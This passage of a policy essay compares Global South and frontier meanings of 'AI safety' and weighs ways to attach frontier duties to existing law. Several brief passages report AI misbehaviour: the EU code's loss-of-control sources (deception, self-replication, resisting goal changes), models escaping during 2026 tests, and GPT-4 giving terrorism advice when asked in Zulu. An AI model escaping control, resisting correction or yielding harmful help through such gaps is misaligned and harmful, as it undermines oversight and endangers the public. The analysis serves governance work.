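American policy also used the broad meaning until recently. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) cites the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose first principle was "Safe and Effective Systems". The principle covered independent audits, limits on the use of data, and protection from harms such as discrimination.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the frontier meaning of "safe" to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed advanced AI as an existential risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, then turned their concerns into a technical agenda of five problems. One of the five is robustness to distributional shift, which means coping with inputs that differ from the training data. The retinopathy software that failed on photographs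 from ordinary Indian clinics lacked this robustness, so even this agenda could include everyday failures.

The critics are right about the order of events. African and Indian drafters did not take a word from frontier researchers, and the term "absorption" should not imply that they did. But a gap remains, because the African Union's definition is also much narrower than the engineers' meaning, which covers both bad diagnoses and epidemics.

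Critics' more important complaint is that the frontier meaning is itself narrow and hides harm people are suffering now. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from the institutions and societies where people use it. A model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do damage when a welfare office uses it without an appeals process. Orembo gives the example of machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". She adds that proposals such as transparency reports depend on working courts, regulators and newspapers that can act on what a company discloses.

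Orembo says frontier concerns are legitimate and deserve serious attention, but she asks who gets to decide what counts as a safety problem. Okolo is more critical, arguing that safety debates have dwelt on speculative existential risks and played down present harms to society. Anthony and colleagues say the main risks to the Global South come from long-standing patterns of extraction, exclusion and marginalisation. They describe how Tanzania wanted AI to help plan road maintenance, but existing algorithms had been trained on data from smooth American and European roads, while more than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt.

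Lazar and Nelson (2023) made a similar case in *AI safety on whose terms?* before the Bletchley summit. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

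*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides some data on how narrow the research is. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. This difference comes partly from Silva's definition, which deliberately limits "safety" to highly capable systems and counts most work on social bias as ethics. But ethics researchers had also largely neglected the Global South. Only 42 of 4,226 ethics papers were in the category for Global South and decolonial perspectives.

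Silva also found surprisingly little work on catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The count probably understates the field's interest, since methods for understanding or training models can also help prevent catastrophes, and developers publish much of their work outside conferences. It still suggests that a government looking for ready-made tests would find fewer in the academic literature than it might expect from the attention to "AI safety".

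Others make the opposite complaint, that broadening the word confuses different problems. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the venture capitalist Mike Solana objects to using one term for both human extinction and the diversity of people in generated images. He is right that these problems need different tests and experts, but engineers use "safety" for both a loose stair and a nuclear reactor without treating them alike.

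### The case from within the Global South

The dispute does not divide North from South. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poorer countries should care because of their particular weaknesses. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks. Both lead authors have worked at the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa.

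They give six reasons for concern, of which the first five are close to what critics of frontier safety already worry about:

- AI could replace the cheap labour on which many exporting countries depend, in factories as well as call centres.
- It could make armed conflict more destructive, in regions that already have the most of it.
- It could help authoritarian governments keep power for longer.
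- It could manipulate people more effectively.
- It could deepen the subordination of their cultures.
- Developers do not know how to ensure that the most advanced models always act in line with human values, which could lead to catastrophe, possibly including human extinction.

Abungu and colleagues use Myanmar to show how fast a foreign technology can spread. Less than 1% of the population had internet access in 2011, and about 44% had it by 2020. Internet access gave people information and business opportunities, but some used the new platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

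If weak institutions make ordinary AI more dangerous, as Orembo argues, they should make very capable AI more dangerous too. This is the best answer to Floridi's charge that fear of advanced AI is a rich-world preoccupation. Abungu and colleagues conclude that being concerned about AI "in a general way will not suffice", which is in effect a warning against absorbing frontier risk into general concern about AI. Their argument is weaker on what a government without frontier developers can do, because showing that a country is exposed does not give it influence. Most of their reasons would also justify better courts and stronger labour protection, whether or not highly capable AI arrives.

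Speakers from the Global South at the Brookings webinar also disagreed with one another. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program defined AI safety as work to prevent societal harm from frontier systems. Jam Kraprayoon, speaking about Southeast Asia, worried that frontier models would strengthen the criminal networks behind scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America has no clear definition of AI safety and that the term has no perfect Spanish translation.

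### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Critics of the frontier meaning say that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. The exclusion claim implies the opposite worry, that rules on present harm leave no room for addressing catastrophic risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the critics' fear on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

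Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the next, larger experiment. In every group of that larger experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

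This is good evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, at least for public opinion in two rich countries. It is much weaker evidence about ministries, because an official who spends a week on biological risk has a week less for faulty benefits software, while a survey respondent can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. Hoes and Gilardi also do not report whether reading about immediate harms made people less concerned about catastrophe, the effect that matters for the exclusion claim.

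Silva's figures give a partial view of competition between safety and ethics research. Safety grew thirteenfold as a share of conference papers, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. At the machine-learning and language-processing conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, below that of safety. The total number of ethics papers still rose because the conferences were growing. A ministry whose staff and budget are not growing cannot expand its work on both in the same way.

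Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing as campaigners, report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If this holds outside the countries where researchers usually test such messages, attention to present harm could increase public support for regulating AI, though the resulting rules might not cover frontier developers.

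## How frontier duties can be added to texts about trustworthy AI

Public support for rules on present harm helps advocates of frontier safety only if they can add their own duties to those rules. The attachment claim is that they can, because it is easier to extend a broad term already in law than to introduce a new one. A legislature that has passed a law on trustworthy AI has already decided whether to regulate, which agency is in charge and how large the fines are. A new duty added under the same heading can rely on those decisions. Supporters of a separate bill on catastrophic AI risk would have to win those arguments again, and opponents could object to the bill's title as well.

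In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) make a version of this claim for Africa. They count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and suggest using these and similar laws as "starting points" for AI safety.

The claim is only about how easily duties can be added. Even if it is true, it may be of little use, because the duties that are easiest to add may also be the weakest.

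### Sharing a word without sharing its meaning

A boundary concept is a term loose enough that different groups can use it to work together while each keeps its own meaning. The historian of science Ilana Löwy used the idea in 1992 to explain how immunology grew as a discipline. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, applies it to trust. According to the paper, computer scientists break trust down into properties they can measure, lawyers connect it with accountability and reduced risk, and philosophers prefer to call machines reliable and reserve "trust" for the people behind them. The paper proposes that researchers stop looking for a single definition and cooperate while using different ones.

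The groups may agree on the word "trustworthy" and nothing else. Two laboratory scientists who mean different things by a term will probably notice when their results don't match, but ministries have no such check. One ministry could pay for tests of how well a model understands Swahili and another for tests of whether it helps people make pathogens, and both could report progress on trustworthy AI for years without noticing the difference. The shared word is more useful when the groups have to write something specific together, such as a test protocol or a legal clause, because they then have to decide what to test.

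### What the EU AI Act asks of frontier developers

The EU AI Act is the main precedent for adding frontier duties to a text about trustworthy AI. Its first article says that one of its purposes is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and much of the law concerns particular uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. But it also places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of what those models could do.

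The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

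A developer can work out this figure before training starts, which makes it much easier to apply than Brazil's test of impact on rights. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model carries none.

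Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building such a model. They must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. They must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among its possible sources. India's guidelines use "loss of control" mainly for systems that are hard to predict, whereas the European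 meaning would be familiar to people who test frontier models. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, but the law still applies to both.

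### Whether the word "trustworthy" got the duties in

The order of events suggests that the word "trustworthy" did little to bring rules for general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. The European Commission presented the Act as a law for trustworthy AI when proposing it in April 2021, but the proposal had no rules for these models. National governments began discussing such rules before ChatGPT existed. Their main worry was that a general-purpose system could end up inside a high-risk product without anyone having checked it. They adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

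The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its version of the AI Act in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed self-regulation. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules, while groups worried about frontier risk lobbied for them. In December, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk.

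Some of the Act's content came from a summit on frontier AI rather than from the EU's own list of trustworthy qualities, which had lost most of its passage on long-term risks in 2019. A recital listing risks that international efforts had identified includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words are in the Bletchley declaration, which governments agreed at the summit a month before the EU negotiators reached their deal.

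The duties for models with systemic risk, set out in Article 55, do not legally depend on the word "trustworthiness" either. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues find that the word appears in the Act's binding provisions only in Article 1, on the law's purpose, and Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct.

When ChatGPT forced European lawmakers to consider general-purpose models in 2023, they had an unfinished bill that already included fines and a regulator. That probably mattered more than the bill's vocabulary. The word "trustworthy" may have helped a little, since it would have been awkward to pass a law for trustworthy AI that exempted the best-known AI product in the world, but there is no way to test this. The European case is therefore good evidence that the vocabulary does not prevent lawmakers from adding frontier duties, but much weaker evidence that it helps them do so. It also suggests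 that timing is important. Brazil's bill is still open to amendment, while a country that has just passed its law may have to wait years for another chance.

### Enforcement and the limits of a market law

The Commission's AI Office could only deal with developers informally during the first year of the duties. It has been able to compel them since 2 August 2026, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this change as the start of the real test. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents and access to models, and can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

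The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

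OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their models' break-ins, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked for more, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

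The Act may not cover these break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued the exemption puts such tests outside the AI Office's authority. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the most detailed frontier duties in force do not apply to the events of 2026 that most resembled loss of control.

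The gap exists because the EU attached the duties to a law based on its power to regulate its internal market. That law mainly governs what companies offer in the market, and a model still inside a laboratory is not yet on offer. A frontier duty added to an existing law comes under that law's limits, including its rules on when duties start to apply.

A country that copied the European duties would need people to enforce them. The AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. Even so, Uuk reports that researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results.

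Adding frontier duties to a broader AI law did not make them secondary in Europe, where they became enforceable before the law's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Those rules cover accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and are much closer to what most governments mean by trustworthy AI. In late 2026 the Commission could fine a developer for failing to assess loss of control, while a bank with a biased credit-scoring model did not yet have to meet the high-risk rules, although other laws still applied to it. Critics who fear that frontier risk will draw attention away from present harm could reasonably cite this.

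### An off switch and a "responsible" company policy

In May 2024 the OECD added a smaller duty to its principles for trustworthy AI. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The clause covers the system's own behaviour and applies even when harm is only a risk. Officials in Egypt and in the Latin American countries that adhere to the principles can cite it without asking their governments to accept a new idea.

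The words "as appropriate" in the clause leave much to the discretion of whoever runs the system. The clause also assumes that someone still controls the system, but nobody can decommission every copy of a model whose weights are public. A developer could also provide an off switch without checking, before release, whether the model would interfere with it.

The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, took the argument from trustworthiness further at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He said that without public trust even the most powerful AI tools would struggle to gain broad adoption, and concluded that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test, monitor and audit. This uses an ordinary policy word to justify a frontier-safety measure. But the argument depends on the public being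 able to see the danger. People may trust a chatbot that is dangerous in a way they never encounter, and concern for adoption then gives no reason to pause until after an accident.

Anthropic used the word "responsible" for a comparable purpose in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities as they grew, and not to train or release more capable ones until it had safeguards to match. This fits the ordinary meaning of "responsible AI" well, so a ministry with a responsible-AI policy could ask its suppliers for the same kind of commitment without new vocabulary. The weakness is that the company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, and Anthropic has revised the policy several times.

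### One duty rewritten for five kinds of law

Suppose an official wants to require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and to withhold it if those capabilities exceed a threshold. Parliament will not pass a new statute, so the official has to reword the rule to fit an existing law.

| Type of law | The rewritten duty | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
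| Reliability | Test whether the model does its job, and withhold it if it fails too often | The developer's duty, the timing, the threshold | The dangerous capability, since a model that gives correct weapons advice has not failed |
| Data protection | Assess the risk to people whose data the model uses, and do not start if the risk stays high | Action before harm, and a regulator that already exists | Every danger that does not involve personal data |
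| Non-discrimination | Compare results across groups, and withhold the model if the gap is too wide | The developer's duty, the timing, a numerical threshold | Harm that falls on everyone alike |
| Consumer protection | Do not sell a model that you know, or should know, is highly dangerous to customers | Withholding, and a reason to test | Much of the harm that customers do to others |
| Product safety | Test for dangers in foreseeable use, do not sell an unsafe model, and recall it if a danger appears later | Nearly everything | Models still in the laboratory, and copies that nobody can recall |

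The reliability version reverses the original test, because a more capable model passes more easily. A drafter could fix this by making refusal part of the job, so that a model counts as unreliable if it helps with a weapon. But a failure rate that is acceptable for ordinary tasks may be too high here. If a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Refusals also offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights and can train the model to stop refusing. The reliability version is better suited to loss of control, since a drafter could require a model to behave the same way in use as it does in testing.

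One advantage of data protection over the original rule is that the duty can apply before training begins, and to a model that the developer never releases, because training usually involves personal data. But the duty covers only personal data, so it is a poor fit for most frontier risks. It would not cover the genome of a virus, for example.

A non-discrimination duty would not by itself rule out a model that helps users poison people, because such a model could treat everyone equally. The duty is more useful when applied to safeguards. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reports that people can more easily get harmful answers from models in languages with little training data, and that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. A rule that safeguards must work equally well in every official language would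 oblige the developer to test dangerous requests in Zulu. However, a developer could also satisfy the rule with safeguards that are equally bad in every language.

Consumer protection is awkward to apply when the customer is also the attacker. Someone who buys a subscription and uses it to make a poison has still received the service they paid for. Brazil's consumer code partly solves this by treating all victims of a defective product or service as consumers, whether or not they bought it. The rule still fits poorly when a company uses a model internally or gives it away.

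### Why product safety comes closest

Several steps of the frontier-safety argument are already part of product-safety law. Makers of medicines and cars must test them before anyone is hurt, and regulators can keep a dangerous product off the market or order a recall. The law also covers products that can be dangerous because they work as intended, such as strong painkillers.

Much of the necessary law already exists in the Global South. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 lets a central authority order the recall of dangerous goods and the withdrawal of dangerous services, and a chatbot is more naturally a service than a good. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act of 2008 lets its regulator require the recall of unsafe goods. A recall can work better for a chatbot than for a car, because many owners never bring in a recalled car, while a company that keeps the model on its own servers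 can switch it off for everyone at once.

Product safety law is still an imperfect fit for frontier AI. Manufacturers are usually expected to anticipate careless users and curious children, but a knife maker is not held responsible for a stabbing, so the drafter would have to mention deliberate misuse explicitly. Regulators also approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits to patients are greater, but that reasoning is harder to apply to a model whose worst effects would fall on millions of people who never used it. There is also no agreed test, comparable to a crash test for cars, of how much a model could help someone misuse a pathogen, so setting the threshold would need technical work that most ministries cannot do alone.

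The European precedent also supports this. The EU modelled much of the AI Act on its product-safety laws, from checks before sale to withdrawal and recall. In 2023 it covered frontier models by extending these rules more than by extending the meaning of "trustworthy". The dispute over laboratory tests shows the drawback of this approach, because product law normally starts to apply when something goes on the market.

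### The African agenda

Several groups in the Global South have tried to combine the two meanings of safety in one programme. Segun and colleagues, most of them at African institutions, define AI safety broadly, as a scientific field that deals with the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier models.

The rest of the paper is mostly about the ordinary meanings. One heading includes "loss of control", but the text under it covers military drones, armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons, private military contractors and terrorist propaganda. The main fear there is that the wrong people will control the AI, rather than that no one will be able to control it.

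Segun and colleagues propose five actions: a policy approach based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum. Frontier risk comes up in the plan for the institute, which would mainly test locally developed models and study regional risks but should also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. This would be difficult, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, according to a count they cite.

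The early-warning system would monitor what people post and broadcast for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, so it could not warn of a dangerous model before release. The forum might be more useful for frontier safety. It would negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of African Union members, partly to secure better security safeguards. It could also ask for evidence from dangerous-capability tests as part of a deal, though Segun and colleagues do not suggest this.

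They also cite an index of responsible AI in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on "safety, accuracy and reliability". Even this figure may overstate attention to frontier risk, for the same reason as Iluobe and Selvan's safety scores.

### Two Brookings papers and a research network

In a Brookings paper on African capacity, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo warn that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation or even human extinction, and write that AI safety is at its core about protecting human rights. This connects frontier risk to human rights, much as Brazil's rights-based definition of systemic risk could. They call for international oversight of model development, but their recommendations are more modest. They want the Africa AI Council, a new body set up by an alliance of 40 African countries, to convene an expert working group and then create a permanent task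 force.

The task force would make sure that deployed models meet its safety standards. Those standards could cover dangerous capabilities, but the task force would only act after release, when the developer has already made the important decision of whether to release the model. The working group would also seek a place for Africa in the international network of AI safety institutes, where members may learn about risks they would not otherwise hear about. The proposed actions could therefore address catastrophic risk, though that is not the stated purpose of any of them.

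A second Brookings paper, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), defines safety to include everything from catastrophic misuse to bias and lost jobs, and presents it as a condition for growth. Its examples include M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which people adopted partly because they trusted its security, and a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government that cost about 2.4% of annual GDP.

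The Costa Rican example, a cyberattack, supports frontier duties better than the Kenyan one, a payment service. Cyberattacks are a frontier risk, and finance ministers already understand their cost. Users of a payment service notice when their money disappears, but they would not notice whether a developer had tested a model for help with pathogens, so the need for users' trust gives the developer little reason to run the test. The paper also wrongly equates 10% of Africa's GDP with $4.12 billion, although the continent's GDP is in the trillions. Its closest proposal to a frontier measure is that India use the 2026 summit to renew attention to the risks of advanced AI, but the summit's declaration did not mention safety.

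At that summit, civil society and research groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The session title had called it an "AI Safety Research Network", as preserved in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The network's founding partners include the Global Center on AI Governance, where several of the African agenda's authors work, and IIT Madras, where the chairman of India's drafting committee heads a centre on responsible AI.

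The network announced five projects, on multilingual benchmarks, harms related to gender, public procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems. None mentions catastrophic risk. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission mentioned the dangers of frontier models and the report by Bengio and colleagues, but moved on to the lack of benchmarks in Indian languages. The work is clearly valuable for safety in the ordinary sense. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages the phrase translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency.

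The network still uses the word "safety". In May 2026 it announced a Global South AI Safety Report, with a first edition due before the 2027 summit in Switzerland, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The report is to cover "context-specific" harms and gaps in existing safety frameworks. Its editors could include frontier risk, since a safeguard's failure in Zulu is context-specific and may be catastrophic, but the announced plan doesn't require them to.

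Of the five projects, procurement offers the most direct way to add a frontier duty. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab helped to found the network, called procurement an important lever for countries that want to shape the market. A ministry can put a condition in a contract without waiting for parliament. The guidelines could ask for dangerous-capability tests in the languages the ministry's staff and citizens use, alongside the checks on accuracy and bias. A small ministry acting alone might lose its supplier, so the condition would be more likely to work if several governments adopted it together.
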